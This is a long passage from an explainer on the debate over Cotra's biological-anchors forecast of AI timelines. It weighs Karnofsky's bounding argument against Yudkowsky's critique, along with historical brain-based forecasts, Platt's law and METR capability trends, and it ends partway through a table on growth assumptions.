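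The commenter accepted the logic but saw no reason to fix the size, because brains improve with data differently from current networks, and the first AGI would probably differ from both. The commenter thought it reasonable to treat the anchors as "a loose prior", a rough starting estimate, and then update on the current state of machine learning and its rate of progress. This gives biology more weight than the AI Futures Project's model does, since a prior still matters when the measurements are poor. In 2022 the measurements were a handful of benchmark scores, and the commenter already thought they should outweigh the anchors.

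## The case that brain comparisons still carry information

Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the Bio Anchors report but kept using it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he grants that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI in one enormous training run. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first and attract money, data and attention, until some combination of them can automate enough of science. He also grants that Cotra's model ignores factors that are bound to matter, whereas climate models, as he understands them, combine every major influence on temperature to predict a particular value. He therefore uses Cotra's model only to limit the range of dates that a reasonable person could defend.

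Two further arguments support the anchors. Decades ago, people who used the brain to forecast AI chose dates that now look plausible, and the brain has many abilities that benchmarks don't test.

### The brute-force route as a latest date

If brute force can produce a transformative model, a developer can build one that way once it can afford the training, and anyone who has found a cheaper method by then will use that instead. Cotra's phrase for this, which Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), is "that route or any cheaper route". A forecaster therefore doesn't need to know how developers will build transformative AI, because a cheaper method can only bring the date forward.

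The same reasoning in probabilities is

P(transformative AI by year Y) ≥ P(brute force affordable by Y) × P(brute force works by Y, if affordable)

For example, if the two terms on the right were 60% and 75%, the probability of transformative AI by that year would be at least 45%, and routes that need less compute would add to it. Cotra's compute model estimates the first term. The second is a judgement about machine learning, and the bound is soft because that term is below 100%.

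The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the second term was low. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay attacking the whole method, he guessed that if developers scaled the GPT design up to the size of a brain, its performance would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky replied that he was not relying on that exact design, but thought something fairly close to it was a strong contender, given decades of improvement. AI systems have since gone far beyond GPT-3, which favours Karnofsky, but developers have also changed how they train them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that from 2024 they greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks. Yudkowsky's guess was only about the older approach, which nobody has tested at the size he described.

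Karnofsky turned the bound into ranges for three dates:

| Transformative AI by | His probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

He reasons that developers will be "swimming in compute" by 2060. They could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take a great deal of computation to attempt even once, and they would have had 40 years to solve other problems. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. Mild surprise usually means a probability of 60–65% to him, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof. By 2100, developers could afford as many computations as all the animals in history have performed.

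The lower ends of these ranges follow from the bounding argument, but most of the upper ends don't, because an argument about the latest plausible date gives no reason to doubt an early one. Karnofsky based his upper end for 2060 on his sense that transformative AI didn't "feel around the corner" in 2021. His upper end for 2036 is based partly on the anchors, since the computation would still be out of reach by then if training needs long horizons, and otherwise on the number of uncertain things that would have to go right.

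Forecasters who use capability trends have since exceeded both caps. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that can do all of AI research is 2031, and he gives a 6% chance that AGI still won't exist in 2050. The lower ends of Karnofsky's ranges are compatible with those forecasts but no longer rule out anything that people in the debate are likely to claim. Scott Alexander wrote in 2026 that most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

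Even the lower ends depend on more than the anchors. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's median as 2040 with her aggressive settings, 2050 with her best guesses and 2090 with her conservative ones. The conservative settings give only a 2% chance by 2036, well below the 10% that Karnofsky treats as a minimum. Karnofsky adds probability for a feedback loop outside the model, in which profitable AI products attract investment that makes computation cheaper and algorithms better.

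### If biology had the better algorithm

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay proposed another way to justify the bound, one that doesn't assume the methods of 2020 will work at brain scale. In the comments, Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm keeps improving over some range of computation, beyond which more computation adds little. On this view, new algorithms mainly extend that range, so performance can keep rising as computation grows.

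Chess gives some support for this. Paul Christiano described a comparison between Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, and a modern program. Modern algorithms would have let a team win that championship with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the computation by much more than a factor of 1,000. But software looks far more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs can't make good use of that much computation.

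Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, argued that if Xu's picture is right, the amount of computation biology uses is an upper bound on what AI will need. Suppose researchers always find the best available algorithm soon after the computation to run it becomes affordable. AI will then match biology with the same amount of computation, or with less if biology's algorithm isn't the best. The argument fails if evolution found an algorithm better than any researchers can find. Kosoy also doubted that performance would rise smoothly with computation across very different algorithms.

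She then raised a harder problem, which is what to count as biology's computation. Forecasters can count three quantities, and the resulting bounds are decades apart:

- **The brain's running speed.** By Kosoy's reckoning, computers passed Moravec's estimate in 2008.
- **A human lifetime.** This is about 10²⁴ FLOP before Cotra's adjustments. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, wrote in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that the largest training runs had passed it about two years earlier.
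- **All of evolution.** Cotra's figure is 10⁴¹ FLOP. Continuing the rough calculation used earlier for her other anchors, developers could afford this in the early 2070s.

AI did not match people when computers passed the first two levels. Either biology's algorithm is better than the ones researchers had found, or those counts leave out something biology needed. Those counts do leave out evolution's search for the algorithm. Including that search makes the bound much more likely to hold, but allows dates as late as the 2070s.

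Kosoy's version also does not support the neural-network anchors, to which Cotra gives most of the weight, because no animal ever did the computation they estimate. Xu replied that forecasters could still express the requirement in terms of 2020 computation and track how quickly better algorithms reduce the actual amount needed. Kosoy asked what such a unit could mean if no realistic amount of computation would produce transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. They did not resolve this. Kokotajlo, who thought 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough, said he didn't put much weight on the neural-network anchors either.

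Erdil avoids part of the difficulty by separating the cost of finding a training algorithm from the cost of using it. He lists what would be enough to build a network that can do any cognitive task a person can:

1. about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run it;
2. about 10²⁴ FLOP to train it;
3. a training algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit set by the size of the genome, which some form of evolutionary search could find with much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP;
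4. as much training data as a person takes in during a lifetime.

In 2025 he thought developers could already meet every condition except the third for most tasks. To estimate when they might meet the third, he assumed that the computation needed to find the algorithm was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude within a range. The range started at the total developers had already used, at most 10³⁰ FLOP, and ended at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, a figure he derived from physical limits on how much computation evolution could have performed. He expected developers' cumulative total to grow 1,000-fold by 2030. That growth would cover three of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude, giving a 20% chance of meeting the condition by then, which he halved to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

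Erdil considers 10% too low, because a developer can make up for a worse algorithm with more training. The result depends only weakly on the biology, since replacing 10⁴⁵ with Cotra's 10⁴¹ raises the 20% to 27%. It depends more on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, which reflects ignorance about the search because nobody has a measurement to use instead. Erdil's calculation gives a reason to take early dates seriously, but it doesn't single one out.

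### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his best-known estimate on the retina, the part of the nervous system he could most easily compare with a working program. His *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) describes a million nerve fibres leaving the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement at one point of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second.

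In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing speed by multiplying his figure for the retina by the ratio of their neuron counts, about 10,000. This gave 10¹³ operations a second. He then extrapolated the historical fall in the price of computing. In a passage that Christiano quotes in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Moravec forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

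Moravec was right about the supercomputer. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he reports that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their speed at over ten trillion operations a second. Human-level AI didn't follow, and readers disagree about whether he had predicted it would. The AI Futures Project lists him as predicting human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers. Christiano thinks that reading is uncharitable and that Moravec meant sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. The writer Gwern Branwen reads Moravec's later hardware forecasts as dates when serious research could begin, since researchers would need time to turn the computation into capable systems.

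In the 1990s, Moravec scaled up his estimate of the brain's computing power from the retina by volume instead of neuron count, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. This raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ operations a second, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030. He also moved his date for AI later. According to the AI Futures Project, he forecast 2040 in 1999, while the headline of his magazine article *Rise of the Robots* says machines will start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

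In 1999, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil combined a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10¹⁶ operations a second, with Moore's law, the regular growth in transistors per chip, and forecast human-level AI for 2029. He has kept that date since. Shane Legg has long given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. The AI Futures Project traces his forecast to 2001, but *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI*, a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, dates his public statement to a blog post at the end of 2011. Legg now attaches the date to what he calls "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects AI covering the full range of human thought three to six years later.

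The AI Futures Project, which prefers benchmarks, calls this record "surprisingly good". Its own median dates for an automated coder are around 2030, close to Kurzweil's and Legg's. Karnofsky, whose own median was about 2060, made a similar point in 2021 about Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020. He thought it looked impressive for a technology that nobody knew how to build, especially compared with the common view that the technology was not worth thinking about.

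Both judgements compare old forecasts with newer forecasts. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates have not yet arrived, so crediting them with accuracy relies on the expectation that AI will reach human level at about that time. The list also leaves out Moravec's early misses. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. His *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from 1978, suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". He had used a brain estimate of 10¹² operations a second, a tenth of his 1988 figure. He made some of these forecasts conditional on a large research programme that never happened, which excuses part of the error but also shows how much he had to assume besides the brain estimate.

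### Platt's law

Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's model had enough adjustable inputs to reproduce whatever date felt reasonable. He explained the clustering of such forecasts with Platt's law, a quip by Charles Platt that people always forecast strong AI for thirty years after the date of the forecast. Cotra's 2020 report fit this pattern, with a median of 2050.

The data on Platt's law are ambiguous. The research group AI Impacts charted past forecasts by the year they were made, and Matthew Barnett added a line showing where they would fall if each put AI thirty years away. He thought the law held up fairly well for something half in jest. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander agreed from looking at the chart, but he also reported Karnofsky's objection that people who look at it ignore the outliers. Karnofsky expected a line properly fitted to the data to fall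 some way from Platt's and to predict a later date than Cotra's.

He also denied that her model pushes its users towards thirty years. His own median after reading the report was forty years, and he knew several people who had read the same analysis and arrived at fifteen or fewer. He took more seriously the weaker charge that forecasters have been saying "a few decades" for a few decades, but he replied that they may have been right to say so. If transformative AI arrives around 2060 or sooner, "a few decades" was a good forecast for much of that time.

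Platt's law can also explain the record that defenders of the anchors admire:

| Forecast | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 2010 (supercomputer) to 2030 (personal computer) | 22 to 42 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | 30 |
| Moravec, 1999 | 2040 | 41 |
| Legg, 2001 | 2028 | 27 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2050 | 30 |

A good forecast date is weak evidence that the brain estimate produced it, because someone in 1999 who knew nothing about brains and guessed "thirty years" would have matched Kurzweil's date exactly. Moravec and Kurzweil also published estimates of the brain's computing power that differed by a factor of 1,000 within about a decade of each other, yet Kurzweil's higher estimate came with a date inside Moravec's range.

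The law does worse at predicting how forecasts change. If habit alone set the dates, each forecaster should have moved their date one year later every year. Moravec did move his later, but Kurzweil and Legg kept theirs fixed while the remaining time shrank from decades to a few years. Cotra moved hers ten years earlier after two years. Hardware trends gave these forecasters a basis for their dates, though a fixed date alone can't show whether a forecaster was well informed or stubborn.

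### Abilities that benchmarks don't cover

METR measures its time horizon mostly on software tasks, whereas a human brain can do every cognitive task that AGI would have to do. The AI Futures Project therefore has to use judgement to get from coding to general ability. It extrapolates coding performance to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, then calculates its milestones for general ability "very roughly", in its own words.

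Erdil argues that extrapolation is the more reliable guide to progress on tasks that AI can already do at some basic level, and that the brain is a better guide to tasks that AI can't do at all. When every system scores near zero on a benchmark, there is no trend to extend, but the brain still shows that the task is possible with a certain amount of computation and data.

His evidence is a series of forecasts that proved poor. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do best on tasks that programmers could specify in advance. Then deep learning produced systems that do tasks nobody knows how to write rules for. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text, all of which people considered central to AI by 2025.

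A more recent example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add 0.7% to output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, are exposed to language models, and automating 23% of those would be profitable, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. Labour makes up half the cost of these tasks and AI saves 30% of it, so costs fall by 15% and productivity on those tasks rises by 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%. Erdil finds this reasonable for a better version of existing language models, but expects AI to learn many tasks outside that 20% over ten years.

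These examples count against forecasters who assume AI will keep its current range of abilities. They count less against METR's approach, because a rising time horizon already means AI is completing tasks it used to fail. The remaining gap is in kinds of work that have no good tests. In 2025 Erdil named remote office work and robotics as two such kinds.

A forecaster can't get much detail about such tasks from the brain's computing power either, because the same 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for all of them. The estimate alone doesn't show which will be automated first. Erdil infers an order from Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is easier to automate than seeing and moving, which people do without effort. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* explains this by evolution: people have practised abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000 years and aren't very good at it. Erdil therefore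 expects scientific reasoning to be exposed to automation, although some economists treat scientific skill as protection against it. His argument relies on how brains evolved and would hold however many FLOP they perform.

### What remains when capability data exist

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky concedes that Bio Anchors offers no "affirmative argument that you should change your mind" to someone who expects AI soon for other reasons. His case against early dates was mostly that nobody had given a strong argument for them, and that the burden of proof was on those who proposed them. He meant the report for people who assumed that transformative AI was far off and could be ignored.

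When he wrote this in 2021, the concession made little practical difference, because few people had measurements that pointed to an early date. Forecasters can now offer METR's trend as the argument he said was missing. Whether that argument is strong enough depends on how far the trend can be extended, but the anchors don't give a competing reason to expect a late date.

Brain comparisons can still serve as a check on dates from capability trends. Tom Davidson's model, which takes its compute requirement from the anchors, originally gave 2040 for AGI. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for the faster growth in compute and algorithms since then, and Epoch AI's GATE gives 2034. These dates are close to those from METR's trend, even though the compute requirement comes from a different source. The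 agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but they all assume similar growth in effective compute, so an error in that assumption would shift all the dates together.

The bound would matter most if capability trends stopped holding. Suppose time horizons stopped growing in 2027 because benchmarks had become unreliable, or because developers had run short of training tasks in a few fields. A forecaster would have no trend to extend, but could still reason that developers will eventually be able to afford the brute-force route, and that researchers would have decades to remove the obstacle. If horizons stopped growing because deep learning had reached its limits, the brute-force route would probably fail for the same reason. The forecaster would then be left with only the evolution anchor and a latest date in the second half of the century.

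## The case that brain comparisons never told us when

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the anchors never contained any information about timing, so he doesn't think better evidence made them obsolete. His 2021 essay is a dialogue in which he argues first with an imagined Hans Moravec in 1988 and finally with an imagined Open Philanthropy in 2020, and he gives both much the same answer.

### Three factors and one graph

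On his account, the date of AGI depends on three things:

1. how much computing power is available over time;
2. how quickly people learn about cognition and algorithms;
3. how much computing power it takes to build AGI at each level of that knowledge.

One way to write this is that AGI becomes possible in the first year t in which

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where C is the available computing power, K is knowledge and R is the computing power required given that knowledge. C rises over time and R falls as people learn more, so the two lines should cross at some point. This is why Yudkowsky is willing to predict that AGI will arrive eventually. To say when, a forecaster needs both lines, and can only graph C. Ignorance of either of the other factors is enough to ruin the date.

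Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science: every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end without knowing today's minimum. Someone could guess that the minimum is 200, note that the smartest people have IQs of about 190, and calculate that the world has 15 years left. That answer would be only as reliable as the guess of 200. Adding error bars or guessing the number in several ways wouldn't make it more reliable.

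Cotra's model does include all three factors. She forecast computing power from prices and spending, represented growing knowledge as algorithmic progress, and used the anchors to estimate how much computing power would be required. Yudkowsky objects that her figures for algorithmic progress and the requirement have no connection to the facts they are supposed to describe.

Yudkowsky tests Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress by applying it to past systems. If better algorithms halve the required computation every two or three years, researchers should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice its computation and only techniques from before 2017, when the transformer, the network design that GPT models use, was introduced. They should also have been able to reach professional level at Go with 2006 techniques and 8 to 16 times the computation of DeepMind's AlphaGo. He finds this absurd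 because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to work out how to train deep networks.

Cotra replied in the comments that her definition of a year's requirement allows for some research by a good team with a few years to work on the problem and as much money as it needs for computation. She thought such a team could have matched GPT models a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she was unsure of the ratios. This makes the backward test less absurd, but it makes her rate harder to check, because we can't observe what such a team would have achieved in 2006.

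Carl Shulman, another commenter, defended the emphasis on computing power. He thought hardware accounted for more of the progress under any plausible split of the credit, because computation had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy answered that even a constant number of researchers keeps producing new algorithms. She asked whether chatbots like ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. If they couldn't, no amount of computation would have been enough with the knowledge of that time, and a forecast that halves the required computation at a steady rate has no starting value. Cotra's report does mention breakthroughs that turn an impossible training problem into a feasible one, but nobody has charted when those occur.

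### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky thinks that predicting when AGI will arrive from the brain's computation is as bad as predicting it from the brain's energy use. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. People reject that argument because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He expects that they would reject the argument from computation too if they knew as much about how brains and the first AGI use computation.

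His main example of the difference is speed. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do anything quick in about a hundred consecutive steps, and it compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one with the same number of operations, but the reverse is not generally true, so some tasks that take the brain an enormous number of operations may take a chip very few. Partly for this reason, he is confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that needs less computation than a brain. His argument implies that brain-based estimates of the computation needed are too high, but we can't use it to predict when anyone will know how to design such a mind.

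AI researchers have also changed how their programs use computation. In 1988 a chess program chose its moves by searching through possible ones, with no separate training phase for Moravec to include in his estimate. In 2007 the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 models. Researchers at the time had no standard way to get better results by putting far more computation into one model.

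In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says he would be interested in a forecast based on power use if power use behaved the way computation does. AI performance would have to improve systematically as systems used more power. AI's power use would have to be approaching the brain's just as AI began to succeed at vision and speech, and AI would have to have shown insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect. There would also have to be no better measure available.

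This is a good answer to the analogy, since AI systems have improved with computation over many orders of magnitude, and there is no similar record of them improving as their power use approaches 20 watts. It does less to show how much computation a machine would need to equal a person. The comparison with insects bears most directly on that question. Yudkowsky uses a similar one against Moravec, arguing that if equal computation meant equal ability, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. Both men could be right if machines made better use of their computation in 2021 than in 1988, but that improvement is the growth in knowledge that Yudkowsky says nobody can graph.

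### New methods before brute force

Yudkowsky does not expect anyone to do the brain-sized training run that Cotra describes, because researchers look for cheaper methods and three decades is long enough for an intensively studied field to change completely. If AGI arrives around 2040, he expects developers to have reached it by a route that forecasters in 2021 didn't know. Some researchers may already have known the route in 2021 if AGI arrives in 2025, but then the forecast of 2050 was wrong anyway.

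Yudkowsky suggests that people who insist on using biology track how the computation needed for AGI falls from one anchor, rerunning evolution, toward another, running a single brain. With the knowledge of 1960 and unlimited hardware, the quickest way to AGI might have been to rerun evolution, which would take about 10⁴³ operations. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a network by many small corrections, reduces that number by about ten orders of magnitude. Later discoveries should bring it closer to the number needed to run a single brain.

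Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Cotra's model already does this. It puts most of the probability between the lifetime and evolution anchors and moves it downward as algorithms improve. He thought her rate of improvement was too slow because it left out the important new ideas that appear about once a decade, but he would have kept the model and changed the rate. Yudkowsky doesn't trust even his own version, calling it a clever argument that wouldn't predict timing well in practice.

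Karnofsky mainly objects that Yudkowsky attacks an assumption Cotra never made. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes her saying that her point about cheaper routes also covers a completely different paradigm. Karnofsky also doubts that a new paradigm will necessarily dominate by 2040. Deep learning had been the main source of breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspects that paradigms changed more often before 2012 because the field was making less progress.

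This answers part of the three-factor argument. If methods close to today's would work with some known amount of computation, then later discoveries can only make the date earlier. A forecaster could therefore say something useful about the date without knowing most of R and K. But the forecaster has to know one value of R, the computation required at today's level of knowledge, and Yudkowsky denies that anyone does.

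A latest date is also different from a median. Karnofsky quotes Cotra's view that her probabilities were most reasonably read as "a rough central estimate", because she thought the reasons to expect earlier and later dates roughly balanced. Yudkowsky mostly attacks that reading, and the bounding argument does not support it.

A reader of Karnofsky's reply made the objection more general, arguing that evolution and human researchers take different paths through the space of possible designs. Until someone shows how the paths are connected, the reader argued, we can infer little about the computation one requires from the computation the other requires. Another reader answered that the paths are connected because researchers learn from brains, and deep learning is partly an attempt to reverse-engineer brains. Karnofsky claimed only that it is reasonable to guess that people will need no more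 computation than evolution did. He conceded that the comparisons involve a lot of guesswork and that the argument depends on some shared intuitions.

Yudkowsky's position had a gap too, which his imagined Open Philanthropy points out. If brute force might not work at all, 2050 could be too early as easily as too late, so he can't call the forecast uninformative and also say it is predictably late. He concedes there is "some justice" in this and separates the two claims. He thinks the anchors provide almost no information about timing, and that his own view of AI happens to suggest earlier dates. A reader can therefore accept the first claim without the second. He declines to name a year but acknowledges that he behaves like someone whose median is well before 2050.

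### What scaling has delivered

Yudkowsky did predict that a brain-sized GPT model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, and later models help to test this. He wrote that it might behave as GPT-4 would, "but not much better". OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, so he was comparing two hypothetical models.

He expected the model's loss, the error that training reduces, to level off. So far the evidence is against him. Astral Codex Ten reports that the scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computation and data, have mostly held. But the loss could still level off for a GPT model of the size he described.

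Newer systems are harder to score against his prediction. Developers have expanded reinforcement learning and now let models use much more computation while answering (test-time compute). GPT-5, which has a time horizon of over two hours, is therefore not the kind of model his prediction was about. A defender could argue that the plain GPT recipe produced about one more generation of progress and that the later gains came from these additions.

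*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* reports him saying that GPT-N plus "a few other things" could lead to existentially dangerous AI, which is some evidence that he thought additions might be enough. This makes his view of scaling less pessimistic than the prediction suggests, but also hard to test, since every developer makes some additions.

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that by February 2026 there had been no new paradigm of the kind he understood Yudkowsky to expect. He considers test-time compute interesting but too small to qualify. Some of his critics think it is exactly what Yudkowsky meant, because it changed what developers get for additional computation. Others reply that using more test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, which limits how far developers can scale it.

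Whether Yudkowsky was right depends on how large a change has to be to count, and he set a lower bar than Alexander does. He wrote that even an improvement within deep learning would invalidate Cotra's calculation if it halved the compute required faster than every two years. Alexander cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, which halves the compute required roughly every eight months. By Yudkowsky's standard, he was right to distrust the calculation even though deep learning is still the dominant paradigm. But Cotra's model can represent faster algorithmic progress with a different input, so this doesn't show that the model was useless.

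Alexander credits Yudkowsky with a different argument. Yudkowsky had reasoned that AGI would arrive before Cotra's date either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better in the meantime. Alexander thinks the first has turned out to be true, and calls the reasoning "basically on the mark". Yudkowsky had spent most of the essay on the second possibility, though, and doubted that scaling up GPT would get very far. Alexander's verdict is also provisional, because he is judging a forecast of AGI by what forecasters now expect.

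### Averaging the anchors

A critic who replied to Alexander on LessWrong in 2026 thought he had been too generous to Cotra's method. The critic begins with Fermi estimation, multiplying several rough guesses to get an approximate answer. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, some of the errors cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√5, or a little under five. That is impressive for a few minutes' work. But the method only works if every guess is roughly right, because a single guess that is wrong by a factor of a million will probably make the answer wrong by about as much.

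Averaging has a similar limit. When two studies of the same malaria programme contain random errors, their average will usually be closer to the truth. Cotra's anchors, however, are rival guesses about what AGI requires. Averaging them makes sense only if whoever chose them understood the problem well enough to include something close to the right answer. Otherwise, averaging can make a set of bad guesses look like a careful estimate.

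The critic takes the evolution anchor as evidence that the list was bad. More than 90% of its computation comes from nematodes, and the critic thinks the nervous systems of individual worms obviously have no bearing on how humans evolved. In the critic's parody, an economist forecasts growth of 2.5%, with a 10% chance that the return of Christ ends all economic activity and a 10% chance that aliens arrive and multiply output 100,000-fold. The two extremes cancel out, but including them would make a prime minister doubt the 2.5% forecast too.

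The critic was responding to Alexander's earlier defence in Astral Codex Ten. Alexander argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving the average near the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a training horizon of hours to days. Removing the other anchors barely changes the forecast.

Cotra's weights support him on the median. Dropping the lifetime anchor, the evolution anchor and the 10% she reserved for requirements above all the anchors leaves 75% of the weight, and the median of that remainder still falls within the medium-horizon band. The extremes matter more for the tails, since the evolution anchor and the reserved 10% account for much of the chance that transformative AI takes until the end of the century or longer.

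Including the worms does little harm by itself. If they account for nine-tenths of the computation, removing them reduces the anchor from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which is still the largest of the six. Cotra mainly used this anchor as an amount that would very probably be enough, and including irrelevant animals only makes it a more cautious upper limit.

The critic has a stronger case about the middle of the range. The medium-horizon anchor could be wrong even though high and low guesses balance around it, because its value depends on the effective horizon length, which Cotra chose mostly by judgement. Alexander admits that he can't tell whether the model worked as intended or succeeded by luck.

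Finally, the critic argues that forecasts should be judged by whether they were correct, and that Yudkowsky's was much better than Cotra's. Accuracy is the right standard, but there is only one forecast to judge, the event hasn't happened, and Yudkowsky gave no probabilities to compare with hers. A sound method with one bad input could also produce a date twenty years too late.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a December 2025 post, Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement had bad timelines, that they reached them through invalid reasoning, and that those beliefs controlled funding. He asks readers to correct him if he is wrong.

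Defenders of the anchors argue that even a shaky argument can reasonably change the mind of someone who starts with almost no opinion. In 2020 most people thought AGI was very far off, and they had to act on some view of its timing. Critics reply that people can produce a shaky argument for any date. If someone would probably have written a report pointing to 2050 whether or not AGI was going to arrive then, reading it should change a forecast very little. The two sides mostly agree on this rule, but disagree about whether the anchors had even a weak connection to what AGI requires.

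Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people who doubt their own forecasts should move towards 2050 as a neutral default. Being less certain does not automatically mean expecting a later date. A forecast can spread its probability very widely, with a median 50,000 years away, and still imply about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years.

### Whether the argument also applies to capability trends

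In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo said that he used Cotra's framework without her six anchors and entered his own probabilities for how much computation would be enough. A commenter replied that this did not avoid the argument, because Kokotajlo still needed to know what AGI requires, and biology was only one poor way of guessing. The commenter thought that anyone who really knew how to turn computation into AGI would know how to build it, and AGI would then be very close.

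Forecasters who extrapolate METR's time horizon avoid part of this problem. Better hardware and better knowledge both lengthen the horizon, so a forecaster who extends the trend over calendar time does not need a separate graph of knowledge. This works as long as the two together keep producing gains at a similar rate.

METR can measure AI's current capability and how fast it is improving, but not the level at which AI becomes transformative, so forecasters still have to choose a target. How much that choice matters depends on how fast the measured quantity is changing. Raising the target from one month of work to 125 years of work delayed the forecast date by between 15 months and five years, depending on the shape of the curve. The medians of Cotra's anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, or between 30 and 50 years at her growth rates. Yudkowsky's claim that ignorance of one factor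 ruins the whole forecast is therefore too strong for a fast trend, provided that the target lies on the scale being measured.

Other parts of his essay are more of a problem for forecasts based on trends. Around 2004, Yudkowsky asked Ray Kurzweil how Moore's law could stay on the same path for decades after computers matched people. Human engineers had produced the trend, and Yudkowsky saw no reason for it to continue unchanged once AI systems were doing the research thousands of times faster. METR's trend also comes from a period in which people did most of the research. The AI Futures Project tries to model what happens when that changes, but it has to rely more on judgement.

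Yudkowsky also warned that people can always find a trend afterwards that makes events look predictable. He wrote that somebody in 2040 would claim that everything since 2020 had happened on trend, but that nobody could say in advance which trend they would choose. METR introduced its measure in 2025 and applied it to models going back to 2019, so only the early part of the series is open to this objection. Later results have tended to show faster progress than forecasters expected.

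Those results provide the kind of test Yudkowsky wanted from Cotra. He thought a model good enough to produce a median of 2050 should also make bold predictions about the next few years, and hers did not. He doubts that anyone can predict AGI's arrival well when it is still far off, and he advises people to plan on no more than two years of warning, half the span of Greenblatt's extrapolation.

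## Whether the anchors or the growth assumptions made the 2020 forecast late

Nobody can score Cotra's 2020 forecast yet, because transformative AI hasn't arrived and her median date of 2050 is still 24 years away. Many forecasters now think 2050 is too late, some by as much as twenty years, although some expert surveys still produce medians close to it. If the forecast is late, it matters which part was wrong.

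If Cotra's estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI was too high, that counts against the anchors. If her only error was underestimating how fast effective compute would grow, the anchors may be sound, and forecasters could keep them and correct the growth rate.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective that the growth assumptions made the forecast late. He thinks Cotra got almost everything right except algorithmic progress, and that correcting this input would have brought her forecast close to what people expect today. He relies on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared the growth rates in Tom Davidson's extension of Cotra's model with Epoch AI's measurements.

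### Expected and observed growth

Alexander and Crox give different figures for both expected and observed growth, so the table shows both comparisons. Each figure is a yearly multiple, so 1.3 means growth of 30% a year.

| Input | Cotra's assumption for 2025–2040 | Observed (Crox) | Expected (Alexander) | Observed (Alexander) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 1.4 | 2.5 | – | – |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 | – | – |
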